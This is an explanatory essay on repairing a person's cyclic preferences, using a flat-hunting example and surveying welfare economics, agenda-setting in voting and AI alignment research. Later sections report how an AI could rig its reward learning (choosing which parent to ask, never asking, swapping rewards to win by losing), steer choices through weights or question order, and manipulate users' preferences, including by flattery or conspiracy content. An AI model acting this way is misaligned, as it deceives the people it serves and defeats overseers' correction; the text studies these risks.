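Most reasonable ways of idealizing a person may lead to similar preferences. If so, the choice between them would not matter much, and the idealized self would have real authority. If not, they might still agree in rejecting some options, which would be useful even without a complete ranking. But A, B and C are each best on something the person cares about, so there is little reason to expect different idealizations to agree on a favourite.

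### Whether to repair at all

All of these arguments assume that the person's preferences need repairing. Some philosophers deny this. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, points to evidence that people often construct their preferences when they face a decision, instead of consulting a list they already have. Kim argues that this evidence seriously challenges the traditional view that a rational person's beliefs and desires must all fit together. On a less demanding view, Lichtenstein's student could be reasonable both when choosing between the two bets and when pricing them, even though his answers conflict.

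The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that cyclic preferences can be rational. A standard example is Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A person wears a device that causes pain, controlled by a dial with many settings. Each time they turn the dial up by one setting, they receive $10,000, but they can never turn it down again. No single turn makes a difference they can feel, so they always prefer to take the money. But if they keep going, they end up in so much pain that they would give back all the money to return to the start.

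These preferences form a cycle, because the person prefers each setting to the one before it and the first setting to the last. Yet each preference seems sensible. To repair the cycle, one would have to say that at some setting the person should prefer to turn down $10,000 to avoid a difference they cannot feel.

Andreou's solution is to consider how people sort options into categories such as good, acceptable and terrible, as well as how they compare them with one another. A person who keeps turning the dial will eventually move from a good situation to a terrible one, and it is rational to stop before that happens, even though they would still prefer one more turn. Some stopping points are clearly wrong, though there may be no single correct one.

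One can accept much of this without the categories. If rationality includes rules about sequences of choices as well as single ones, a person could pick a stopping point in advance and would be irrational to go past it. Categories still help explain why some stopping points are better than others. In either case, the person avoids the agony without changing any of their preferences.

The obvious objection is that cyclic preferences cost money. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes how competition could push AI agents that others can exploit in this way towards coherence. The stamp collector who pays 10 cents for each swap seems to need a repair for the same reason.

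She could limit her losses with a rule about sequences, such as never paying for a stamp she has already given up. Starting with stamp A, she would pay for C and then for B, and refuse to pay to get A back. She would lose 20 cents instead of paying for trades forever, but she would end up with B, although she started with A and prefers it to B. To avoid that, she would have to look ahead and refuse the first swap. The rule therefore protects her fully only if she can foresee the trades, which is harder in a real market than in a philosopher's example.

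*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people's values can be too different in kind to fit on one scale, so their preferences may be incomplete without being irrational. It proposes that an AI assistant should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree to, instead of maximizing a utility function inferred from its user's choices.

On this basis, an assistant could check the rents for the flat-hunter, measure the journeys to work and leave out the damp flat. It could point out that the flat-hunter was about to pay a second deposit to return to a flat they had already turned down. If they asked which flat was best, it could tell them that A was cheapest, B quietest and C nearest to work, and let them decide.

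This approach is weakest when the person cannot decide in time. If all three landlords want an answer tonight and the flat-hunter is on a plane, the assistant has to take one flat or lose them all. Sorting the flats into categories does not help if all three are good. The assistant could avoid the problem by asking beforehand what to do in this case, and the flat-hunter might tell it to accept the good flat whose landlord replies first. The flat-hunter would then have authorized the result without ranking A, B and C.

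## Acting only on what the repairs share

Even if no argument singles out one repair, all the acceptable repairs may rank some pairs of options the same way. A cautious assistant could act only on these shared rankings and leave every other pair open. For example, the repairs described so far all put the damp flat D last, so the assistant could turn it down without deciding which repair is right.

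This helps less with A, B and C. If the flat-hunter chose only once between each pair, the fewest-changes repair returns three tied rankings, which prefer these flats:

| Pair | A-B-C | B-C-A | C-A-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A |
| B or C | B | B | C |
| C or A | A | C | C |

No row has the same flat all the way across, so the three rankings agree on nothing.

For the full record of 60 choices, the fewest-changes repair returns A-B-C and both score-fitting repairs return B-A-C, so an assistant that accepted only these three repairs could rule out C. But giving travel half the weight produces C-A-B, and if that repair is also acceptable, the repairs no longer agree on the order of any two options. Someone therefore has to decide which repairs are acceptable before the assistant can use what they share.

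### Never overruling a choice

We could try to avoid that decision by using the choices themselves. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks x above y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This rule ranks A, B and C above D, because the flat-hunter always rejected D. It doesn't rank A, B and C against one another, because the flat-hunter chose each of them over each of the others at least five times.

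Knowing the context of each choice would not change this. Suppose a person follows a coherent order in each context, and every menu can come up in every context. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation then ranks x above y exactly when the person does so in every context. This avoids weighting money, noise and travel, but no pair of the original flats has the same order in all three contexts.

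The relation is attractive mainly because it never overrules a choice. If someone picks an option from a menu, the relation ranks no other option on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion with this property makes more comparisons. If another criterion ranked x above y and theirs did not, the person must have chosen y at least once when x was available, and the other criterion would imply that this choice was wrong.

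The relation can't contain a cycle if we know what the person would choose from every menu. If there were a cycle, we could offer the person all the options in it. Whichever one they picked, another available option would rank above it, which contradicts the definition.

If we know only the choices between pairs, the relation can contain the same cycles as those choices. With one choice for each pair of flats, it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Asking the flat-hunter to choose from all three removes the cycle. If they pick A, the relation no longer ranks C above A, and A becomes the only flat with nothing above it. But the same would have happened to B or C if they had picked that one. The top-ranked flat is just their latest choice, which may depend on what was on their mind.

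Collecting more choices can also make the relation less useful, since a single exception removes a comparison for good. Suppose the flat-hunter clicks on the wrong flat 2% of the time. The chance that they pick D over A at least once is 33% after 20 choices between the two and 87% after 100, when the assistant probably can't rule out even the damp flat. Caliari (2023), in *Behavioural welfare analysis and revealed preference*, ran an experiment in which people answered questions about time and risk, then reported their preferences. Methods that avoid this problem matched the reported preferences significantly better.

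Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence from psychology or neuroscience could help identify less obvious cases.

Bernheim and Rangel object to the seemingly easier rule of trusting whichever choice a person makes more often, because frequency can be counted in many ways and people may decide best in rare conditions. They also doubt that asking the person which choices should count would settle the matter, because the answers could conflict too, as higher-order preferences can.

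None of this gives a reason to exclude any of the flat-hunter's rounds, because thinking about noise is not a misunderstanding. But excluding any one context would let the assistant rule out an option. Without the noise rounds, A always beats B, so the assistant could rule out B. Without the travel rounds it could rule out C, and without the money rounds it could rule out A.

### Checking each preference against other options

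Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, takes a different approach, which starts from a person's preferences between pairs and keeps those that no other option calls into question. In the transitive core, x ranks at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

- If z is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as y.
- If y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

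Here "at least as good" refers to the person's original preferences, which may be inconsistent.

The core works well when people fail to notice small differences. Suppose three flats have commutes of 20, 24 and 28 minutes, and a person notices only differences of more than five minutes. That person is indifferent between 20 and 24 minutes, and between 24 and 28, but prefers 20 to 28. The core ranks the 20-minute flat above the 24-minute one, because the 28-minute flat seems as good as the 24-minute flat but worse than the 20-minute one. Similar reasoning puts 24 minutes above 28. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the complete order in cases like this whenever the options vary continuously and differ enough overall.

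When the majority preferences form a cycle of three, the core keeps none of them. The preference for A over B fails the test because C beats A but loses to B, and the other two fail in the same way. Nishimura treats mixed choices between two options as indifference. On that reading, the flat-hunter is indifferent between all three flats, and the core ranks them as equal. This is a stronger claim than leaving them unranked. If the flats were exactly equal, a £5 cut in A's rent should make it the best, whereas someone who cannot compare them might still be undecided.

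The core can also discard many comparisons because of one odd choice. Suppose a person's choices between ten flats follow a single order, except that they prefer the worst flat to the best. The fewest-changes repair reverses only that preference. The core keeps only the 28 of 45 comparisons that are among the eight middle flats, so the best, second-best and worst flats all have nothing ranked above them.

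Nishimura shows that the core is the only method that meets six conditions. One of them, prudence, forbids a method from ranking x at least as high as y unless the person already does. Any strict ranking of a cycle breaks this condition because it has to reverse at least one preference. Someone who would accept one reversal to get a complete ranking has no reason to accept prudence, so the proof gives them no reason to use the core. If the person's preferences don't compare every pair of options, no method meets all six conditions.

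### When a cautious criterion contradicts a repair

We might expect a cautious criterion to say less than a repair without ever contradicting it. An example from Apesteguia and Ballester shows that this is wrong. With convenient numbers, a person makes 100 choices among three options:

| Available | Chosen | Times |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | 49 |
| y, z | y | 49 |
| x, y, z | y | 1 |
| x, z | z | 1 |

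The swaps index counts the available options that a ranking puts above each chosen one. It returns the ranking x-y-z, which requires two swaps, while every other ranking requires at least 49.

Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks z above x because the person never chose x when z was available. It also ranks y above z, so when all three options are available, y is the only one with nothing ranked above it.

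The transitive core puts y above x. Apesteguia and Ballester apply it by treating x and y as equally good, since the person has chosen each when the other was available. But z is better than x and worse than y, which breaks the tie in favour of y. Both cautious criteria therefore rule out x, which the swaps index ranks first.

Bernheim and Rangel's relation rules out x because of two choices, the only ones in which x and z were both available. The swaps index ranks x above z because of the other 98 choices, none of which offered both. The swaps index seems more convincing if people sometimes choose by mistake, since two choices are then weak evidence, but the direct evidence about x and z should count for more if mistakes are rare. So we need an assumption about errors to decide between the relation and the index, even though the cautious criteria were supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

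The example also shows that two kinds of caution can lead to different actions. An assistant that never overrules a choice would rank z above x, but one that acts only on what all acceptable repairs share could not make that ranking if it accepted the swaps index.

### How much ambiguity remains in real choices

These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how many options the two criteria leave open in two sets of real choices. They used a stricter version of the core, which makes no comparisons in Apesteguia and Ballester's example.

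One set came from an experiment with 102 Italian students. Each student chose between plans that paid €48 in two or three instalments over nine months. The plans were split into two groups of four, and each student made 22 choices, one from every possible menu within each group.

The other data set covers ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 Americans who lived alone. Bouacida and Martin combined each month's purchases into a bundle of six types of food, such as dairy products and frozen food. They took each month's menu to be all the bundles the person ever bought and could have afforded that month.

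| | Students | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| People with inconsistent choices | 53% | 100% |
| Pairs ranked by Bernheim and Rangel's relation | 80% | 99.2% |
| Pairs ranked by the transitive core | 76% | 98.5% |
| Average options left per menu, Bernheim and Rangel | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Average options left per menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |

All the rows after the first cover only people with inconsistent choices. Even for these people, both criteria came close to leaving a single option on average. This is the best evidence that inconsistency often leaves little doubt about what someone wants most. Individual results varied somewhat, however. No inconsistent student had a complete ranking, and for 9% of them Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranked half of the pairs or fewer.

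The evidence from the students is stronger than the evidence from the shoppers. Among the students, Bernheim and Rangel's relation ruled out an average of 46% of the options on a menu. Ruling out all but one option would have meant ruling out 58%. When Bouacida and Martin repeated the analysis with simulated people who chose at random from the same menus, the relation ruled out only 22%. The students' choices must therefore have been fairly coherent.

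For the shoppers, the relation ruled out 95% of the options, but it also ruled out 94% when the purchases were random. Budgets probably explain much of this. If someone spends $300 one month and $200 the next, they could usually have afforded the cheaper bundle in the first month but not the more expensive one in the second. The relation then ranks the more expensive bundle higher, and the person had no chance to contradict it.

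Bouacida and Martin also tested the relation on menus they had left out when constructing it. The options it left open included the students' actual choice 91% of the time, but the shoppers' only 69% of the time. In nearly a third of the shoppers' cases, an assistant that relied on the relation would have ruled out what the shopper bought. The core did better, with 94% for the students and 80% for the shoppers, partly because it left more options open.

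### What determines how many options are left

Two features of the data explain most of the differences between people. One is the number of direct conflicts, meaning pairs in which the person chose each option at some point when the other was available. The shoppers averaged about 29, out of 7,140 pairs. The other is whether the unranked pairs involve options near the top. These features explain 99% of the variation in how sharply Bernheim and Rangel's relation narrowed the students' menus. For the shoppers, they explain 65% when combined with how complete each shopper's comparisons were. For the core, adding how many of the short cycles are direct conflicts explains 90% of the variation for the students and 85% for the shoppers.

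Bouacida and Martin illustrate the second feature with two people who each waver between the same two options. One of them prefers a third option to both, so the wavering doesn't matter when all three are available. The other likes the third option least, so the two options they waver between both remain candidates.

The flat-hunter is an extreme case of the second kind, because all the conflicts are among the best three flats. Flats A, B, C and D can form eleven menus of two or more. If the flat-hunter never chooses D, Bernheim and Rangel's relation leaves an average of 1.9 flats per menu, compared with 1.32 plans for the inconsistent students. It leaves three flats on the menu that matters most, the one with all four.

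The two data sets also leave out the situations in which we would expect the most conflict. Nobody tried to influence the students by changing how the plans were presented, and Bouacida and Martin warn that the criteria could leave more options open when someone does. Each student saw each menu only once, so there were few opportunities for a change of mood or a slip to remove a comparison. The shoppers stayed single, did not retire and did not move to another market area during the ten years, which should have kept their preferences unusually stable. Combining a month's food into six categories also hides any inconsistency in their choices between brands. Neither group was making a rare and important decision, such as choosing a home.

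Retirement saving is a better test of framing, because many workers keep whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401k Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov found that how much ambiguity remains about the best default depends on why people keep it and on which of their choices count. Goldin and Reck went further in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, finding that for a broad class of models, nobody can determine the best policy without knowing whether sticking to the default reflects a real preference or a mistake. Depending on the answer, the best policy tends either to minimize opt-outs or to make everyone choose actively. When the two explanations support opposite policies, a cautious employer has little to act on.

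A more detailed model of how people choose may not remove the ambiguity either. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that for three well-known models of imperfect choice, several versions of the same model generally fit the data equally well, even if we observe a choice from every menu. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) points out that rankings derived from a model of attention can also have gaps, but shows that price changes can reveal which of two options is better under its model.

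### Averaging over repairs, or guarding against the worst one

An assistant that has to take one of the remaining flats needs a rule that doesn't depend on the repairs agreeing. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, consider a planner who doesn't know someone's true preferences because the person's choices vary with the framing. They adapt two standard theories of decision-making under uncertainty. One averages over the possible preferences, and the other gives extra weight to those under which a decision turns out badly.

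Averaging requires a weight for each repair. Suppose the fewest-changes repair gives A-B-C, score fitting gives B-A-C and the repair that favours travel gives C-A-B. If the assistant weights the three rankings equally and gives each flat 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A wins with 4 points to B's 3 and C's 2. But two score-fitting methods, HodgeRank and the Bradley–Terry model, both return B-A-C. If the assistant counts them as separate repairs, A and B tie with 5 points each, and adding a third method that returns B-A-C makes B win. As with contexts, splitting one repair into several increases its total weight.

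Guarding against the worst repair requires no weights. In this example it means choosing A, the only flat that never comes last. But with the three tied rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each flat comes last once, so the rule gives no reason to pick one over another.

Utilities could break such ties, but they bring back the problem of putting different utility functions on a common scale. Suppose a repair that emphasizes money gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 6, while one that emphasizes noise gives A 4 and B 9. Doubling or halving all the utilities from the noise repair doesn't change the preferences they represent, but it can change which flat the assistant picks:

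| Utilities from the noise repair | Average for A and B | Flat picked | Worst case for A and B | Flat picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 and 7.5 | B | 4 and 6 | B |
| Doubled | 9 and 12 | B | 8 and 6 | A |
| Halved | 6 and 5.25 | A | 2 and 4.5 | B |

Doubling the utilities from the noise repair gives that repair more influence on the average. It also raises A's worst case from 4 to 8, while B's stays at 6, its utility from the money repair. Even adding the same number to both of the noise repair's utilities can change the worst case. Adding 6 to each raises A's worst case to 10 and leaves B's at 6, so the assistant picks A.

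The assistant could instead minimize the most the person might lose by not getting the better flat. Adding a constant to the utilities then doesn't affect the choice, but changing their units can. With the original utilities, the person could lose up to 5 by taking A and up to 4 by taking B, so B is safer. Halving the noise utilities reduces the possible loss from A to 2.5, which makes A safer.

Any rule that guards against the worst case is also sensitive to which repairs are on the list. Adding one implausible repair that gives A a terrible score could rule A out, however well A does on the others. Averaging limits this by giving implausible repairs little weight, and if the person has a true preference, each weight could be the probability that the repair matches it. But if the flat-hunter has no settled view of how much money, noise and travel should count, none of the repairs is the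 true one. Choosing the weights then means deciding how much each concern should matter, which the flat-hunter has not done.

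## How order and weights let an AI or its designer steer the result

The flat-hunter has not decided how much money, noise and travel should matter, so whoever runs the repair may decide for them. Latitude is the range of results that someone running a repair can produce through choices the person's preferences don't settle. We can measure it by listing every option that comes first under at least one defensible setting of the procedure. A setting is defensible if someone can give a reason for it without mentioning which option it favours. If the list has only one option, nobody can steer the result, but the list for the flats has three.

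### Steering with weights

With equal weights, HodgeRank puts B first. It subtracts a total of 20 from the three margins, in inverse proportion to the pairs' weights.

Suppose a designer gives the comparison between A and B four times the weight of the others, because those two flats are the most likely to stay on the market. The subtractions are then in the ratio ¼ : 1 : 1, so they are 2.22, 8.89 and 8.89. The fitted difference for A over B is 6 − 2.22 = 3.78, and for B over C it is 10 − 8.89 = 1.11, so A comes first.

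Another designer might give the comparison between B and C a quarter of the usual weight because the person made it in a hurry. The subtractions are then in the ratio 1 : 4 : 1, which makes them 3.33, 13.33 and 3.33, and C comes first.

| Weights on A–B, B–C and C–A | A over B | B over C | C over A | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.67 | 3.33 | −2.67 | B |
| 4, 1, 1 | 3.78 | 1.11 | −4.89 | A |
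| 1, ¼, 1 | 2.67 | −3.33 | 0.67 | C |

Smaller changes to the weights would also change the winner. A wins once the A–B comparison has about 17% more weight than the others. Reducing only the weight on B–C can make any of the three win. B wins while that weight is above three quarters, A wins between three quarters and a third, and C wins below a third.

Some options win under more divisions of the 20 points than others. If every way of dividing the points among the three pairs is equally likely, B comes first in 45% of cases, A in 39% and C in 16%. But that assumption is a choice, and treating all weights within some range as equally likely instead would give different percentages.

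No positive weights can put the damp flat D first. The person rejected D by a margin of 20 against each of the other flats, so least squares sets D's score exactly 20 below a weighted average of theirs.

A company can steer a reward model in the same way, by choosing which answers its users compare most often. Xing shows that when people split almost evenly between the options, a Bradley–Terry fit is almost the same as a weighted least-squares fit to the log odds.

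### Steering with order

A knockout compares two options, then compares the winner with the next option, and so on until only one is left. Several parliaments, including those of Britain, Sweden and Finland, vote on amendments this way, according to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015).

If the flat-hunter's majorities decide each match between A, B and C, the flat that enters last always wins, whatever the size of the margins. For example, if A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C.

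A knockout can even select a flat that is worse than another in every context. Suppose flat F is next door to A and identical except for a higher rent, so the person always ranks it just below A and chooses A over F in all 20 rounds. Like A, F beats B by 13 to 7. If the flats enter in the order A, C, B, F, then C beats A, B beats C, and F beats B, so the person gets F.

The *top cycle* is the smallest set of options in which every member beats every option outside the set. When the list is A, B, C, D and F, the top cycle contains every flat except D. Bredereck and colleagues credit the political scientist Nicholas Miller with showing that an option can win a knockout under some order if and only if it belongs to the top cycle. The proof is short if we assume no two options tie.

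Any member X of the top cycle *reaches* every other option, meaning that X beats it, or beats something that beats it, and so on. If there were options X didn't reach, each of them would beat X and everything X reaches, so they would form a set whose members beat everything outside it. Of any two sets with this property, one must contain the other, because otherwise an option found only in one and an option found only in the other would each have to beat the other. The smallest such set would therefore lie among the options X didn't reach, and X would not be in the top cycle.

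X wins if the options enter in order of how many steps X needs to reach them, with the furthest first and X last. Every option three steps away loses to some option two steps away, so once all the two-step options have entered, one of them must be in the lead. Similarly, once all the one-step options have entered, one of them leads, and X then enters and beats it.

Nothing outside the top cycle can win, because the first member to enter beats any outsider in the lead, and no later outsider can beat a member.

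A repair that settles one comparison at a time has the same limit, as Nehring, Pivato and Puppe show in *The Condorcet set* (2011).

Score fitting can rank first an option that would lose a knockout in any order. In Xing's example of uneven attention, A would win every knockout, but the Bradley–Terry model put B first. A designer who can choose the method as well as its settings may therefore have more room to steer the result than one who can choose only the settings.

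### How large the top cycle can be

When options can vary continuously, the top cycle may include almost everything. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters who each have an ideal point in a space of two or more dimensions and prefer points closer to it. Usually, every point loses to some other point, and when that happens, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences.

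We can apply this to one person by treating their contexts as voters. Suppose an assistant controls the heating and lighting in someone's home. When resting, the person wants both at their usual level. When working, they want the heating four steps higher, and when reading, the lighting four steps higher. They accept a change if it brings the room closer to their ideal in at least two of the three contexts.

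| Heating, lighting | Distance from ideal when resting | When working | When reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| +2, +2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| +2, −1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| +4, +1 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| −3, +1 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

Each setting is better than the one above it in two of the three contexts, so the person would accept every change. Yet the last setting is worse than the first in all three.

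This kind of steering has practical limits. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) notes that agenda control requires the agenda setter to know the voters' preferences and the voters to act on even the slightest preference. Moving the outcome far from the centre can also take an impractically large number of votes.

Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, apply the same geometry to one person with several ideal points. They draw a circle around the centre of the person's preferences. If one option is closer to the centre than another by more than the circle's diameter, the person always prefers it. In the heating example the diameter is about 2.3 steps, so no single change can move the room further from the centre by more than that. An assistant that adjusts the room every hour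 could still reach an extreme result through many small changes, whereas a parliament might never hold enough votes to do so.

A long list of separate options can also produce a large top cycle. In *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, Saile and Suksompong (2018) assume that comparisons are independent and that either option has some chance of winning each one. If that chance is always well above 1/*n* for a list of *n* options, the top cycle of a long list almost certainly includes every option.

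Real preferences are more orderly than this. Bredereck and colleagues examined 135 sets of rankings from real elections and other sources. On average, changing the order of a knockout could produce a chosen winner 0% of the time with up to four options and 3.5% of the time with five or more. These rankings came from groups, but the result fits the evidence from students and shoppers that inconsistency often leaves little doubt about the best option.

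Order can still matter a great deal in some cases. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's vote on which aircraft to own. It concludes that, in a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

### Designers, defaults and incentives

A designer may steer the result deliberately. Suppose a letting company earns a higher commission on flat C. It could try different weights until C came first, then defend the final weights by saying that the person had compared B with C in a hurry. An outsider who saw only those weights might find this reasonable. Evidence that the company had tried and rejected other weights would be much more damaging.

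The same thing can happen by accident. If the company's app shows A and B together four times as often as the other pairs, and its software weights each pair's average result by the number of comparisons, A comes first. Perhaps nobody at the company has thought about those weights, but they affect the person just as much as a deliberate choice would. A company also has little reason to examine a default that makes it money.

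An AI can also have an incentive to steer the result, even if its designers are careful and honest. If training rewards an AI for satisfying the preferences it has inferred, it gets more reward by inferring preferences that are easy to satisfy. Suppose C's landlord replies at once, while the other two landlords take weeks. An AI that controls the order of a knockout could learn to make C enter last so that C wins.

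### Learning processes that an AI can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this incentive in an AI that learns its goal while already acting on it. The goal is a reward function, which gives a number to each possible course of events. The paper defines two properties that a learning process should have.

A process is *unriggable* if the AI's behaviour cannot change the reward function it should expect to learn, on average. Let *h* be a complete history of what the AI does and observes, π its policy for choosing actions, and e(*h*) the average reward function it would learn from that history. The sum

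Σ P(*h* | π) × e(*h*)

must then be the same for every policy, and must stay independent of the AI's later actions at every stage.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine how likely each reward function is, and the AI can only discover those facts. In symbols,

P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | *h*),

where R is a reward function and the sum runs over every way the world might be, μ. The AI's actions can affect what it knows about μ but not the link between μ and the reward.

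Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is easier, so the child earns a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is the goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if that is the goal.

| What the child believes about the parents | The learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
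| They answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a career choice that was already settled. If they answer independently, the choice of parent can change the goal, but the child can't know which parent will name the easier career. If the child knows in advance that the parents will name different careers, and which parent will name which, it can pick a career by choosing whom to ask.

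An AI in the child's position would ask the mother even if asking reduced its reward by a point under both reward functions, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice that is certain to leave it worse off under every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice if we relabel its reward functions suitably.

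They also simulated an AI that could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the AI learned not to ask. Without an answer, it split its goal equally between the two careers, so it walked to the money and expected a reward of 4.9. Its reward was −0.1 when judged by the parents' actual wishes. A flat-hunting AI could do something similar by never asking about noise.

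An AI can manipulate even an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the AI can now get its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

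Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is true only in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, as long as we allow enough possible worlds. For the parents who answer independently, this construction gives strange goals. If both would say "banker", it sets the goal to 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward, which makes the averages correct but isn't what either parent said.

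A counterfactual can make any process uninfluenceable. If we tell an AI to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope in an hour, it can write that goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if we instead tell it to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope had we never turned it on. For the flats, the goal could be the ranking the person would have reached by answering a fixed questionnaire without the AI.

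A major drawback of this solution is that someone has to specify the procedure precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Someone with inconsistent preferences may therefore have to give up the chance to correct the result if they notice a conflict later. The designer can also still steer the result. If the fixed questionnaire is a knockout in which C enters last, the AI cannot influence the result, but the designer has already chosen it by setting that order.

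### Changing the preferences themselves

An AI might instead change what the person wants. This is easy with the flat-hunter, because each context brings a different ranking to mind. If a reminder about rent turned one of the seven noise rounds into a money round, the weights would be 9:6:5, and A would overtake B on rank points, 23 to 21.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change people's preferences. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because he hates it, but it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. If the AI maximizes Bob's total score over three or more steps, with each step scored by his preferences at the time, its best policy is to convert him.

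Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Bob's original preferences favour never showing him the theories, while his later ones favour always showing them. The mathematics alone cannot determine which should count, even though the original ones may seem the obvious choice, because the same numbers could describe a person whom an AI helps to change for the better.

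They compare eight objectives for such an AI and find problems with all of them. Five show the range:

| Preferences the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI may gain by making them easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | The person's earlier objections don't count |
| Those the person has at the start | The AI may stop the person from changing their mind |
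| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help the person improve on them, and may still influence the person badly |
| All of them, acting only if none would prefer that the AI do nothing | Often the AI can do nothing |

The usual way of training language models from human feedback is closest to the objective in the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins them over through flattery can therefore score well.

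Making an AI plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. It can remove slow forms of influence, such as converting Bob, because their benefits may come after the period the AI plans for. But an AI that considers only the next click has a reason to show clickbait, even if this makes the user trust it less later. An AI that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

An experiment suggests that ordinary use of an AI can change preferences about AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to 28 days of conversations with an AI about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked, then asked whom participants would prefer to talk to about personal issues. The odds of preferring an AI were about three times as high after personal conversations as after non-personal ones, allowing for initial preferences,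 and 2.25 times as high after open-ended ones. Personal conversations also reduced people's preference for talking to a human.

This doesn't mean that the AI was trying to change anyone's preferences, or that the change was bad for them. Some participants may simply have learned they liked talking to an AI. But a company that used their later preferences to justify offering more AI conversations would be relying on preferences its own product had helped create.

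### Safeguards

The company could commit to a method, weights and order of questions before collecting any choices. This commitment would prevent it from trying different settings until C came first. It would be less effective if the company already knew from similar customers which settings favour C, and it would not correct a bad default.

Rules about order can help too. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally requires the existing arrangement to enter the voting last, so a proposal can replace it only by beating it directly. Suppose the flat-hunter already lives in A. If A enters last, only A or C can win, because only C beats A. The rule prevents the knockout from moving the person next door to F, but it also gives A an advantage just because the person already lives there.

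Random order stops the designer and the AI from choosing which option enters last. This makes the order fair, but the result is still arbitrary, and a designer can influence it by changing which options are listed. Adding F to A, B and C raises C's chance of winning from 4 in 12 to 5 in 12 and lowers A's and B's to 3 in 12 each. F wins the remaining 1 time in 12, even though the person always prefers A to F.

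The company could also report how the result varies. For the flats, it could say that B comes first with equal weights, but A would come first if the A–B comparison had 17% more weight. This is probably the best protection against unexamined defaults, because someone has to examine them to produce the report. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) distinguishes options that win under every order from those that win under only some. If one option wins under every order, nobody could have used the order to steer the result.

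Such a report takes little computation for a knockout. Bredereck and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an order making a given option win, if one exists, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of options. An auditor could use it to check for latitude, though someone who wanted to steer the result could use it too. For weights, someone also has to decide which range to test. A narrow range can hide the latitude, while a very wide one may include settings nobody would defend.

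Even if people set the weights themselves, those weights may not match their choices. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with how they rated those answers. People who prioritized a quality gave better ratings to answers from models that others considered strong on it, but not to answers that scored higher on text-based measures of it. More specific feedback was more informative. For instance, people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. If the same holds for choosing a flat, asking whether someone would accept a ten-minute longer journey for a quieter street may be more useful than asking how much they care about noise.

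*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) also found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written prompts. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a prompt did. The advantage of choices was greatest for people who showed more of a well-known inconsistency in choosing between lotteries, so the people whose preferences most need repair may be the worst at describing them. When participants had a say in which method to use, they often picked the less accurate one. This is a reason to show people what each method concludes about them before asking them to pick one.

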